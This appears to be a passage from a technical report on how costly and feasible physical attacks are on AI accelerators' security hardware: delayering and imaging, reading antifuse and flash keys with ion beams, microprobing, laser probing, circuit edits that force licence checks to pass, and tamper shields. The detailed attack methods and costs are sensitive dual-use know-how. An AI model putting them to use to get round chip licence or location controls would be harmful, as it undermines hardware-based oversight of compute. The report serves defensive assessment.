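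These times quadruple if the attacker needs pixels half as wide, as the finest wires on a current accelerator may require. Several microscopes can share the work, but each needs its own piece of the die or another copy of the chip. At 5 nm and one byte per pixel, the images of one large die would fill about 770 terabytes. The imaging times don't include removing 24 layers evenly across the whole die, which may well take longer than photographing them.

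### X-ray imaging without delayering

Electrons don't penetrate far into a chip, so each layer must be exposed before an SEM can image it. X-rays pass through the chip, but no existing X-ray lens can resolve the smallest structures. Ptychography works without such a lens. The operator moves the sample through the beam in tiny, overlapping steps while a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step. A computer then finds the image that fits all the scattering patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

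In 2024, a team at the Swiss Light Source, a national X-ray facility, imaged a commercial chip of the 7 nm generation at a resolution of 4 nm, the best published for a chip. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team used a focused ion beam (FIB) to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across from the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours.

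So the record method avoids delayering but still destroys the chip. A sample 5 micrometres across covers about 20 square micrometres of circuit. Imaging one square millimetre this way would take about 50,000 samples and more than 200 years.

A variant called laminography tilts a flat piece of chip in the beam, which avoids the need to cut out a tiny pillar. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it on a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. Scanning a disc 40 micrometres across took about two days, a rate of more than four years per square millimetre. The tilt also leaves gaps in the range of viewing angles. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) found that these gaps leave the images ambiguous in depth, even after intensive scanning.

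These times should fall. The Swiss facility has upgraded its X-ray source and has entirely new optics, according to Holler (2026), a physicist on the record-setting team. Physics Today reported that the 40-hour scan could in theory take one hour. Before the upgrade, the laboratory expected about 40 times as much usable X-ray light, which would cut the time to image a square millimetre by laminography to about 40 days. It thought further improvements might raise the gain to 10,000-fold. A square millimetre would then take four hours, less than on a single-beam SEM, but only if the detectors and computers could keep up.

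American facilities are improving too. The Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that makes a full three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day, with a resolution better than 20 nm on a microelectronics sample. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* announces an instrument at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago that can map 10 × 10 mm areas in two dimensions, with access for outside users from mid-2026.

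X-ray equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory has much lower resolution than the equipment at large public facilities. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a three-dimensional resolution of 77 nm on a 130 nm chip, which is too coarse for the lower wiring of an accelerator. For now, high-resolution X-ray imaging requires time at a large public facility. Outside researchers can apply for it, but a criminal might be deterred by having to explain the sample.

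X-rays would be most useful to an attacker who has few samples, or who wants to check a small area that delayering damaged. But the imaging may stop the chip from working. The Department of Energy names radiation damage as a particular concern for integrated circuits, and the published images don't show that the chips still worked afterwards.

### Imaging a security block instead of the whole die

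A laboratory with a multi-beam microscope could photograph an entire accelerator die in weeks, but most attackers have good reasons to image only the part they need. If the security logic occupies one square millimetre, imaging it takes 1/800 as long as imaging the whole die, and an ordinary single-beam microscope can do it in about a day. Fyrbiak and colleagues note that an analyst who knows the region of interest only has to keep that much smaller area flat.

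The saving in human work matters more. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a block of 100,000 cells would produce about 33, which one person could check in an afternoon. The analyst also has far fewer gates to understand, because they can skip the billions of transistors that only multiply numbers.

The attacker first has to find the block. Imaging one layer of the whole die at 20 nm per pixel takes about 28 hours of beam time on a single-beam microscope, and the image should be enough to tell memory from logic and pick out unusual areas. *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (Courbon, 2019) describes a similar, less demanding alternative to full recovery. Courbon images a single layer near the transistors, recognises the standard cells and uses statistics on them to decide where to aim a later attack, so an attacker who only needs to know where to point a laser may not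 need a netlist.

An attacker who images only a small block of the chip may find that its wires lead outside it, perhaps to a clock, a sensor or a second copy of the same check. By then, the attacker may have already removed the layers above and around the block, and would have to start again from the top layer of another die.

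## Reading secret keys out of on-chip memory

An attacker who only wants a key may not need a netlist, and can ruin everything on the chip except the memory that holds the key. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive note in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) that memory is easy to spot because it repeats one small cell thousands of times. They studied the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. The block that stores its keys covers 0.078 square millimetres, about 1.4% of the die, according to their earlier report, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025).

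### Where chips keep keys

Whether an attacker can read a key depends largely on what physically changes when the chip stores a bit.

| Storage | How it holds a bit | What an attacker can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The factory forms or leaves out a small piece of the circuit | The pattern itself, under a microscope |
| Metal fuse | A high current melts a thin link | A gap, sometimes visible in an ordinary light microscope |
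| Polysilicon fuse | A current pushes the metallic coating off part of a silicon strip | A bare patch, visible in an SEM |
| Antifuse | A high voltage punctures an extremely thin insulator | Almost nothing visible, but the cell now conducts |
| Flash and EEPROM | A transistor traps electrons | Electric charge |
| Battery-backed memory | A small circuit stays in one of two states while it has power | The state of the powered circuit |
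| Key from manufacturing variation | The chip measures tiny differences between its own transistors | Permanent damage in some designs, nothing stored in others |

Mask ROM holds the same data in every chip of a design, so it can't hold a key unique to one chip. It is also the easiest type of on-chip memory to read. Video game enthusiasts routinely photograph the mask ROMs of old games and use open-source software to turn the pictures into data.

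Flash can store a different key in each chip, but it needs many extra manufacturing steps, including eleven extra masks in one 90 nm process. Fuses and most modern antifuses need no extra steps, so an accelerator's keys are more likely to be stored in them. *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS* describes antifuse memory that TSMC built on its 5 nm process. Synopsys, which designed the RP2350's antifuse block, sells one-time-programmable memory for 7 nm and below. Balachandran (2025), in *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP*, lists AI as one of the markets for this memory and says it can hold encryption keys.

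Until recently, antifuses had a reputation for being much safer than the alternatives. The insulator in a modern antifuse can be about a nanometre thick, too thin for an SEM to show the puncture. Synopsys advertised that the state of the memory was "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack, and Skorobogatov had made a similar claim. Zonenberg and colleagues knew of a security testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash, ROM and fuses but not antifuses.

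### The antifuses in the RP2350

Raspberry Pi tested that belief in 2024 with a public competition to extract a 128-bit secret from the RP2350's antifuses. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes how some entrants disturbed the chip while it ran. IOActive's team instead tried to see which cells conducted in a chip that was not running.

Their technique, passive voltage contrast, is an established way of finding faults in chips. The team removed the wiring above the memory to expose the contacts, the small metal plugs that lead down to the transistors. They then swept a focused ion beam (FIB) across the surface and formed an image from the electrons it knocked loose. The beam's ions are positively charged, so a contact with no path to drain the charge becomes positive, pulls the loose electrons back and looks dark. A punctured antifuse provides such a path, so its contact looks bright and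 represents a 1, while a dark contact represents a 0.

An SEM image of the same contacts shows no difference between punctured and intact antifuses. The electron beam charges the memory negatively, which switches off the transistor in every cell, so even a punctured antifuse can't conduct. The ion beam's positive charge partly switches those transistors on.

The team still had to work out which contact held which bit, because designers don't lay out memory in the order software reads it. They wrote known patterns into blank chips and looked for them in the images. This took two chips and about three days in the laboratory, including preparation. The IOActive report estimates that a skilled attacker starting from nothing would need one to two weeks for all the initial work.

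After that, a target chip takes about a day to prepare and a few hours of FIB time to read a key. The team read one of the memory's 24 sections in about an hour, so reading all 24 would take about a day. In theory the attacker needs only one target, but the report recommends having spares because preparation can destroy the key. In one early experiment, polishing a sample with an ion beam left an excellent surface but turned every antifuse to 1. Little was lost because the chip was blank, but the same step would have erased a target's key.

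The team could recover only the bitwise OR of two neighbouring rows, not each row separately, because two cells in neighbouring rows share each contact, and the contact looks bright if either cell holds a 1. If the neighbouring row is blank, the result is the key itself. Zonenberg and colleagues think blank neighbouring rows will be common, because the RP2350 sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time, which gives designers a reason to put each key on its own page.

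If the neighbouring row holds random data, the attacker learns far less. A dark contact shows that both bits in a pair are 0, but only about a quarter of pairs meet that condition. The attacker would know about 64 bits of a 256-bit key, leaving 192 in doubt, far too many to guess. In an August 2025 talk, Zonenberg and colleagues said that their first attempt to separate the rows had failed and that they hadn't had time to try again. They proposed using the FIB to ground one row while reading the other, which seems plausible but had not yet been demonstrated.

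### The cost of a 256-bit key

Before this work, the usual argument for antifuses was that reading them was too expensive. An attacker could already cut out a thin slice of the chip and examine it in a transmission electron microscope, which can resolve the puncture. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that each slice takes about a day of laboratory work, and a commercial laboratory quoted them slightly over $3,000 per slice. At one bit per slice, reading a 256-bit key would cost about $770,000 and take about 256 days of laboratory work.

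This cost estimate is probably too high for some layouts because, as the researchers note, one slice may contain several neighbouring bits. With eight bits per slice, the cost would fall to about $100,000. Fine needles can also measure each cell's resistance for much less money, but only one cell at a time.

Renting a FIB costs about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. Four hours would therefore cost $800 to $2,400, less than the price of one slice.

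| Method | Memory | Time for 256 bits | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing, one bit per slice | Antifuse | 256 laboratory days | $770,000 |
| Slicing, eight bits per slice | Antifuse | 32 laboratory days | $100,000 |
| FIB voltage contrast | 40 nm antifuse | 1 day of preparation, a few hours of imaging | $800–2,400, plus preparation |
| SEM voltage contrast | Old flash | About a day | $300, plus labour |

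These figures exclude initial development and the chips themselves. If the chip is an AI accelerator, spoiling a single sample costs more than all the FIB time.

The last row of the table comes from *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (2016). Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods removed the silicon from the back of the die, leaving the trapped charge undisturbed, and used an SEM to distinguish cells by their charge. The method needs about $100 of consumables and a few hours on a microscope that rents for about $100 an hour. They imaged 640 bytes in 9.5 seconds, so the 32 bytes of a 256-bit key would take about half a second. Almost all the work is in preparing the chip and finding microscope settings that don't erase the charge.

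The researchers' chips were about 15 years old, however, with features of 0.35 and 0.21 micrometres. A flash cell in an old chip holds up to 100,000 electrons, while a modern one may hold fewer than 1,000. In one of the three chips, the difference between 0 and 1 was faint, and the researchers had not yet read a whole memory to measure the error rate.

Ten years later, Skorobogatov and Vertal read the whole memory of a 16-kilobyte chip without an error (*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, 2026). The chip came from a van's airbag controller, and an electrical surge had damaged it so badly that part of the silicon had evaporated. They used two blank chips to map the memory and checked the result against its built-in error correction. They put the cost of a suitable laboratory at more than several hundred thousand euros. Burning out a chip's electronics evidently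 doesn't guarantee that its keys are gone. Deleting the keys may not be enough either, because Skorobogatov found in *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* that some charge stays in flash cells after erasure.

### Evidence from newer chips

When IOActive published *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025), it judged that its method applied broadly to antifuses, but it had not tested the method on other manufacturing processes or other vendors' designs. The best support for that judgment comes from a 28 nm chip whose key depends on a similar kind of damage.

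*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*, by Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues, examines a circuit that creates a key from manufacturing variation. Each cell has two transistors of the same design. The chip raises the voltage until the insulator in one of them breaks, and tiny differences between the two determine which one. Earlier papers had described these breaks as invisible to a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

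A commercial laboratory stripped off the wiring and imaged 1,504 cells. Software then compared the brightness of the two transistors in each cell and read 1,503 bits correctly. When set to flag uncertain cells, it flagged seven, including the one it had misread, so an attacker would have to try at most 2⁷ = 128 keys. Each transistor has its own contacts, so the attacker doesn't face the RP2350's problem of combined rows. But the researchers already had the chip's layout, which an attacker would have to recover.

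Designers of high-security devices keep keys in battery-backed memory because a tamper alarm can erase them, and removing the power normally does the same. But a laser can read this memory from outside while it is powered. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues tested this on 20 nm programmable chips in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, and Krachenfels, Lohrke and colleagues (2020) examined a cheaper set-up in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes dropping a chip's supply voltage so fast that its clocks stop before the alarm can erase anything, which leaves the secrets in place to read.

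None of these experiments reached the 3–7 nm processes used for recent accelerators. There is good evidence that a punctured insulator can be read at 40 and 28 nm, and the underlying effect should persist at smaller sizes, since the chip itself can only read a memory cell that behaves differently for 0 and 1. It is much less certain that an outsider can still expose the cells and tell them apart at 5 nm.

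### What different keys are worth

A successful reading may still gain the attacker very little, depending on the key's job.

| What the attacker reads | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Public key for checking firmware or licences | Nothing new, since the key need not be secret |
| Key for decrypting firmware | Reading the firmware and looking for flaws in it |
| One chip's private signing key | Signing location replies and usage reports as that chip |
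| Shared key that both creates and checks licences | Forging licences for every chip that uses it |

The RP2350 can hold the first two kinds. Its antifuses store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key that checks signatures, and may also store a secret key for decrypting firmware. IOActive's method exposes both, but Zonenberg and colleagues stress that it doesn't bypass secure boot. The private key that signs firmware stays with the developer, so an attacker can read the program but can't get the chip to accept an altered one.

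Replacing the stored hash is hard too. An antifuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. A 384-bit hash contains about 192 ones, and the hash of the attacker's own public key would need a 1 in each of those positions. The chance of that is about 1 in 2¹⁹², so trying more keys won't help, and the attacker has to interfere with the check itself.

Reading a private signing key does far more damage. One example is Caliptra, an open design for the security block in graphics processors and other data-centre chips. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia are listed as contributors to its specification. Each chip derives its identity from a secret seed in its fuses. According to the specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts Caliptra, an attacker with that seed could derive the chip's identity key and impersonate the chip. Impersonating the chip would be enough to defeat a ping-based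 location check.

Caliptra lets a buyer add another secret after delivery, so that someone who stole the original seed can no longer impersonate the chip. This protects an honest owner from a thief in the supply chain, but it does not stop an owner who wants to copy the chip's identity.

### Defences for stored keys

The cheapest defence for the RP2350 is complementary storage, which means writing the opposite of each key bit into the neighbouring cell. This works only because the two cells share a contact, which looks bright when either cell holds a 1. With one 1 in every pair, all the contacts look bright, and the attacker would have to cut or ground individual rows with the FIB. The defence needs no new hardware but uses twice the memory.

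IOActive suggests spreading the key across the memory so that an attacker would have to edit nearly all of about 2,000 row wires. At a guessed ten minutes per edit, that would take two weeks of continuous machine time, with many chances to accidentally destroy the sample. A state laboratory could spare the time, but a criminal renting the machine would pay at least $68,000.

Encrypting the memory is a stronger defence. The chip keeps the encryption key in its ordinary logic, where it doesn't form a recognisable block, so an attacker who reads the antifuses gets only scrambled data. To unscramble it, they have to find and understand the encryption circuit among millions of gates. Skorobogatov and Vertal argue that an attacker could get around encryption by exploiting flaws in the memory controller or putting needles on the internal wires. Those methods may work on a functioning chip, but neither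 would work on one as badly damaged as theirs.

Caliptra encrypts its seed this way, but the specification describes the encryption key as a "class" key set in the circuit design, which suggests that many chips share it. If so, an attacker who recovers the key once can decrypt the seed of any chip of that class whose fuses they can read. The attacker would also have less to reverse-engineer than usual, because Caliptra's design is public and its circuitry covers only about a quarter of a square millimetre.

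The specification leaves attacks that open the package out of scope, but it recommends shielding the fuses against invasive analysis. Shielding alone would do little against IOActive's method, because the attacker removes any shield along with the wiring, and the chip has no power to set off an alarm.

Synopsys now sells a version of its antifuse memory that avoids storing the encryption key. Balachandran (2026), in *Strengthening Silicon-Level Security with the Synopsys Secure Storage Solution for OTP IP*, concedes that relying on antifuses alone is "proving insufficient". The chip instead rebuilds its key from a pattern, unique to that chip, that a block of working memory settles into at each power-up. Synopsys lists AI accelerators as a use. An attacker who reads the unpowered antifuses would get only encrypted data, but the key must exist somewhere while the chip runs. *From Temporary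 Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) reviews experiments that preserved the contents of working memory across a restart, and others that recovered old secrets from the imprint they left on the memory's power-on state.

The most reliable protection is to keep on each chip only secrets that are useless on other chips. Public-key licences already meet this standard, and so do location checks if every chip has its own private key. IOActive believes its attack does not significantly increase the risk to designs with per-chip secrets, and sees the serious risk in products that share a secret.

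At accelerator prices, extracting a key costs far less per chip when many chips share it. Suppose an attacker ruins ten accelerators worth $55,000 each and spends another $100,000 on laboratory work. If this yields a key shared by a stock of 1,000 accelerators, the cost is $650 per chip. If every chip has its own key, extracting each one destroys at least $55,000 of hardware, so an attacker who wants to keep using the accelerators needs a method that leaves them working.

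## Probing and rewiring a chip while it runs

An attacker who wants to keep using a chip can tap its wires or change its circuit. In microprobing, the attacker places fine needles on the internal wires of a running chip to read or drive signals. In a circuit edit, the attacker cuts or adds connections with a focused ion beam (FIB), and the change lasts for the life of the chip.

Both methods come from the chip industry. A FIB lets engineers test a repair on one chip before they pay to manufacture a corrected design. *Physical IC debug* (Boit, Schlangen and colleagues, 2008), which has a co-author who worked at Nvidia, describes how to do such work through the back of the die.

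### What a needle can reach

A probing station is a microscope surrounded by small arms that can each move a needle by less than a micrometre. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) describes needles with tips less than 0.1 micrometres across. A glass-like layer protects the top wiring, so the attacker first opens a small hole above the chosen wire, often with a laser. The attacker can then use the needle to read or override the wire's voltage.

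Attackers usually probe the data bus, the group of wires that carries data between the memory and the processor. Kömmerling and Kuhn explain that reading memory cells one by one is rarely practical, whereas everything the processor fetches has to cross the bus. Probing near the processor can also bypass memory encryption, because the chip must decrypt instructions before the processor can run them, and the wires after that point carry plain data. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, a recording from a single bus line can reveal the key of a standard cipher such as AES, unless the chip disguises its computations.

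A 1990s smartcard usually had more than 20 address and data lines, but an attacker might have only two to four needles. If the chip repeats the same steps each time, the attacker can record a few lines per run and combine the recordings, keeping one line in common to align them. Four needles would cover 20 lines in seven runs.

The bus carries only what the processor is using, so a key that the chip hasn't needed yet stays hidden. Kömmerling and Kuhn got around this by slightly damaging the processor so that it could no longer jump from one part of a program to another. It then stepped through the whole memory in order and put every byte on the bus.

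Needles work best on wires that are wider than the tip. The smartcards of 1999 had features of 0.5–1 micrometre and only two layers of metal. In *How microprobing can attack encrypted memory*, Skorobogatov (2017) estimates that an attacker also needs a FIB for chips of 0.25 micrometres and below. Better probing stations can reach smaller features. In *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe* (2013), Janke and Laackmann, two engineers at the German chipmaker Infineon, described equipment that touches signals directly on chips below 65 nm, typically with five needles at once. But the needle still needs a clear path to the wire, and there is none from the front of a running accelerator.

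### How a FIB exposes and changes wires

A focused ion beam (FIB) instrument fires charged atoms, usually gallium, at a chip in a vacuum. A weak beam produces an image, and a stronger one removes material. With a suitable gas in the chamber, the beam can also deposit metal or insulation.

To probe a buried wire, the operator drills a narrow hole down to it, fills the hole with metal and adds a contact pad on the surface. The pad can be several micrometres wide, so an ordinary needle can land on it even if the wire is far too thin. Kömmerling and Kuhn report holes up to 12 times as deep as they are wide. At that ratio, reaching a wire 5 micrometres down takes a hole about 0.4 micrometres wide, and the operator has to avoid or repair every wire in its path.

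The same steps can rewire the chip. If one wire carries the result of a licence check, connecting it permanently to the voltage that means "valid" could make the check always succeed. Smartcard attackers have used a simpler edit. Manufacturers test each card's chip through special circuits and then blow a fuse to disable them. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that attackers reconnected these fuses and used the test circuits to read out the entire memory. *Teardown and feasibility study of IronKey* raises the possibility of using a FIB to create test points on the factory debug circuits of the secure chips in some encrypted USB drives.

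Extra metal layers make probing and rewiring a chip from the front harder. *FIB Micro-Surgery on Flip-Chips from the Backside* explains that working through four or more layers can leave so little room that it is better to work from the back. The back of an accelerator is also easier to reach than the front.

### Demonstrations on secure chips

Kömmerling and Kuhn targeted smartcard processors. A complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a laser cutter cost about the same. They estimated that an invasive attack took hours to weeks in a specialised laboratory and gave the attacker the card's program and keys. Other attackers had reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used for European pay television since about 1994.

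In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small chip-analysis company, showed how he had broken an Infineon security chip from a family used in PCs and the Xbox 360. His slides, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (2010), describe secure chips of the time as having features below 220 nm, at least four metal layers and encrypted memory. He bought chips in bulk, then stripped and photographed some to plan the attack. On an intact chip, he used a FIB to get past the protective mesh and placed needles on the bus that carried the decrypted code. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that he had read almost all of the code and could reach the chip's keys.

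The effort took six months according to GCN, and about nine according to Wilson (2010) in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. GCN adds that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, and that Tarnovsky could now break into another chip in six or seven hours. Dmitry Nedospasov, who later worked with Tarnovsky, said in a December 2013 talk transcribed by C3Subtitles that he had destroyed about 80 chips before his first success, at roughly six hours each. At the $350 an hour that Wilson reports for electron microscope time, those 480 hours would cost at most $168,000, so the commercial estimate looks reasonable. Seven hours on a later chip would cost at most $2,450.

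Tarnovsky's chips cost pennies each. An attacker with the same failure rate would need eighty Rubin accelerators, which at $55,000 each would cost $4.4 million, far more than the laboratory.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible. "You are just attacking one computer," one of its vice presidents said, according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. The damage is limited to one computer only if each chip has its own keys.

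In *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, Helfmeier, Nedospasov, Tarnovsky and colleagues (2013) attacked chips from the back. Nedospasov said in his talk on the work that they thinned the die to about 25 micrometres, dug a trench with a FIB and exposed a wire, which he remembered as being in the third metal layer. They added a metal contact and put a needle on it. They had accidentally shorted two wires, but used the FIB to cut the short and rebuild the connection. The FIB was ten years old and partly broken, and the chips were five to ten years old.

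The team also rewired the configuration fuses of a common microcontroller, which then reported the new settings. In related work, they copied a "physically unclonable function" based on a memory's power-up pattern. They read the pattern from one chip, then trimmed transistors in another to control the values its memory started with. If a location check relied on this kind of identity, a well-equipped attacker might be able to move that identity to another chip. But longer patterns take more work. For a 256-bit pattern, about half the cells would match by chance, leaving about 128 to alter.

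Skorobogatov's 2017 target was a 0.35-micrometre microcontroller from a car security system, with encrypted program memory. He put eight needles on the data bus, fed in chosen values and watched how the processor responded. The encryption was simple scrambling, and he worked out enough of it to make the processor run a tiny program that output the memory's contents. Reading all 64 kilobytes took less than an hour. The probing station cost from $1,000 second-hand, plus at least $200 per needle, and the laser cutter from $3,000 second-hand.

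The attack works because an 8-bit bus has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all. A 32-bit bus has about 4.3 billion, and Skorobogatov estimates that trying them all would take five days at 100 microseconds per attempt. At the same rate, a 64-bit bus would take 58 million years. An accelerator moves most of its data over much wider buses, but a small security processor inside it may well use a 32-bit bus.

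A year later, Skorobogatov's *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?* described reading an early-2000s Hitachi smartcard, a 0.8-micrometre chip with two metal layers. Laser cuts stopped the processor from jumping to other parts of the program, and a needle then recorded the bus one line at a time. He also opened the package of a login token without interrupting its battery power, and the token still worked. This suggests that an attacker could reach keys in battery-backed memory without erasing them, although Skorobogatov did not probe that memory.

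Pirates and commercial laboratories used methods like Kömmerling and Kuhn's many times, but no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the attacks by Tarnovsky, Helfmeier and colleagues, or Skorobogatov on the same chips. Their results are believable because fault-finding laboratories use the same techniques, but each figure for time and samples comes from only one person or group.

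None of these chips is much like an AI accelerator. Phone processors are more similar, and *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) finds little publicly known success in disturbing them with invasive methods, including ion beams.

### Reading signals with an infrared laser

Optical probing uses an infrared laser instead of a needle. The operator shines the laser through the back of the die and measures the reflected light. The University of Florida's *Lecture 19 Optical Inspection Applications* (2021) explains that the voltage and current in a transistor slightly change how the silicon absorbs and refracts light, so the strength of the reflection varies with the signal. The operator can hold the laser on one spot to record its signal over time, or scan an area to map everything that switches at a chosen frequency. The changes in reflection are tiny, so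 the chip usually has to repeat the same operation many times.

In *No Place to Hide* (2016), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used this technique against a security circuit, which they believed no one had done before. They read data from a key generator on a 60 nm FPGA, a type of reprogrammable chip. The key generator was a proof of concept, so the experiment didn't show whether the attack would work on a commercial design with an unknown layout.

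Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, tested optical probing on the encryption built into a commercial FPGA. This type of FPGA loads its circuit from a file, called a bitstream, each time it starts. The owner can encrypt the file to prevent copying, and a circuit on the chip decrypts it with a stored key. The team found the decryption circuit and read the decrypted file as it came out, so they didn't need the key. A lecture from TU Graz (2021) identifies the FPGA as a Xilinx Kintex-7, a 28 nm chip.

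The researchers estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days. They didn't have to thin or polish the silicon, because the package left the back of the chip accessible. The attack worked even though their optical resolution was about 1 micrometre, far coarser than the transistors, presumably because the signals they wanted were far enough apart.

Later experiments dealt with some of the remaining difficulties:

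- **Stored data.** The laser attack on battery-backed memory by Lohrke and colleagues reads data that is sitting still, because it measures how warming each cell changes the supply current. They warned that the attack threatens any chip with the same kind of working memory.
- **Unknown layouts.** *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) used laser measurements of a training chip with known keys to teach software what each key bit looked like. The software could then predict the keys of other chips of the same type.
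- **Data that changes too quickly.** The sudden voltage drop in *Chypnosis* also held data still for slow laser imaging of a Kintex-7. *NonSense* (2026) describes a newer version that uses extreme cold, and notes that laser methods can sometimes recover a secret from a single measurement.

The papers of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all share four authors, so they are not independent confirmation of one another.

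Optical probing suits an attacker who wants to copy an accelerator's private key and keep the accelerator, because it works from the exposed side of the die and leaves the circuit intact. The attacker can repeat it on other chips and expect to ruin few of them. The main doubt is whether the laser can separate signals on a modern chip. *The IC Ultra-Thin Back Surface* (2022) gives the best resolution as about 180 nm, which corresponds to roughly the 40 nm generation of chips, but reports that fault-finding laboratories had succeeded on chips down to 14 nm with the help of experience and circuit simulation. To run such simulations, an attacker would first have to recover or steal the design, which the chipmaker already has.

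### How circuit edits fail

An edit can damage the chip immediately. The beam may cut or short a neighbouring wire, as Nedospasov's team found, and its electric charge can build up and destroy transistors. *Tamper Resistance* describes protective coatings that force the operator to work slowly to avoid such damage.

Other edits appear to work but change the chip's behaviour. New metal has a different resistance from the original wire, and a contact pad adds an electrical load, so the signal may arrive late. *FIB Backside Circuit Modification on Device Level* (Schlangen, Kerst and colleagues, 2007) treats reaching a wire without affecting the circuit's performance as a separate problem. An attacker who only wants a smartcard's key can often slow the card down so that the delay doesn't matter. But an edited accelerator has to run near full speed, perhaps for years, with a hole in the surface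 that normally carries away its heat.

Editing a wire may also break something that depends on it. Kömmerling and Kuhn designed a clock sensor to exploit this. The chip has to trigger the sensor during every start-up, so disabling the sensor also stops the chip from starting, and an attacker would need many edits to get around it. A designer could similarly tie a licence check into an accelerator's normal operation.

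Making many edits to a chip greatly reduces the yield, the share of chips that still work afterwards. If each edit succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, all *n* succeed with probability *q*ⁿ. The table is based on a guess that *q* is 0.9 and an assumption that any failed edit ruins a $55,000 accelerator.

| Edits per chip | Chance that all succeed | Accelerators ruined per success | Loss per success |
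|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.7 | $38,000 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.9 | $103,000 |
| 20 | 12% | 7.2 | $397,000 |

Some failures are repairable, which would reduce these losses. On the other hand, an operator who is still learning would do worse than 90%.

### Repeating the work on every chip

The attacker has to work out an edit only once, but must repeat the opening, thinning and FIB work on every accelerator. At seven hours each, the time Tarnovsky's later chips took, 1,000 accelerators would take one FIB 7,000 hours, or nearly ten months of nonstop work. Renting the machine with an operator at $400–600 an hour would cost $2.8–4.2 million, less than a tenth of what the accelerators are worth. A state laboratory could finish sooner by using several machines. Seven hours is probably optimistic for an accelerator. At that speed, if 10% of the chips were ruined, replacing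 them would cost more than the machine time.

An attacker who extracts a secret shared by many chips doesn't have to repeat the work on each one. *Tamper Resistance* notes that pay-television cards often shared one key, so breaking one card let pirates make many counterfeits, while breaking a bank card exposes only one account. Nohl and Tarnovsky, in *Reviving Smart Card Analysis*, therefore recommend that every card have unique keys. Public-key licences leave no shared secret to extract, so the attacker would have to edit or otherwise interfere with each chip.

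Unique keys don't help if the invasive work reveals a cheaper attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn saw this happen repeatedly in pay-television piracy. Attackers reverse engineered a card in the laboratory, then used what they learned to design an attack that took seconds per card and didn't require opening the package.

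## Shields and tamper sensors, and how to judge them

An attacker who drills into a chip and then runs it has to avoid setting off its alarms. The usual alarm is an active shield, a mesh of monitored wires over the circuit, normally in the top layer of metal.

### How an active shield works

A small circuit on the die generates a pattern of bits and sends one copy through the shield wires and another through the lower layers. A comparator checks that the two match. If a hole cuts a shield wire, the bits on that wire no longer arrive, and the chip erases its keys, resets or stops. Analog shields instead measure a property of the mesh, such as its capacitance. They are cheaper, but the alarm has to tolerate normal differences between chips, and a careful attacker may be able to stay within that tolerance.

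A mesh shield also needs a bit pattern that an attacker can't predict. *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) warns that if the pattern generator is simple enough to reverse engineer, an attacker can supply the correct bits to the comparator from outside the chip. If the pattern is unpredictable, the attacker has to guess each bit, and the chance of passing 20 one-bit checks in a row is about one in a million. *Cryptographically secure shields* (Cioranesco, Danger and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses a small cipher to generate the pattern.

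*Random Active Shield* (Briais, Cioranesco and colleagues, 2012) claims to give the first description in the open literature of a chip designed with a digital shield, including its cost. The paper says that manufacturers usually keep their countermeasures secret, partly because secrecy improves a product's score in security certification. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge a commercial shield.

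Shields need little power. Thales' *Active Shield*, a product sheet from the French electronics company, lists 5 microwatts for 2 mm² on a 65 nm chip and typically less than 3% extra silicon area. At the same power per mm², shielding an 800 mm² die would take 2 milliwatts. The larger drawback is that the mesh occupies a metal layer. An accelerator needs its top metal layers to distribute power, so a designer would probably shield only the security block.

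### The hole-width test

To reach a wire under the shield, an attacker can try to drill between the shield wires with a focused ion beam (FIB). Designers compare the width of the hole with the space available:

hole width = depth ÷ aspect ratio.

The aspect ratio is the depth of the hole the instrument can drill divided by its width. The depth is measured from the shield to the target wire, because the hole narrows as it goes down. If the target is 5 micrometres below the shield and the ratio is 10, the hole is 0.5 micrometres wide where it passes the shield.

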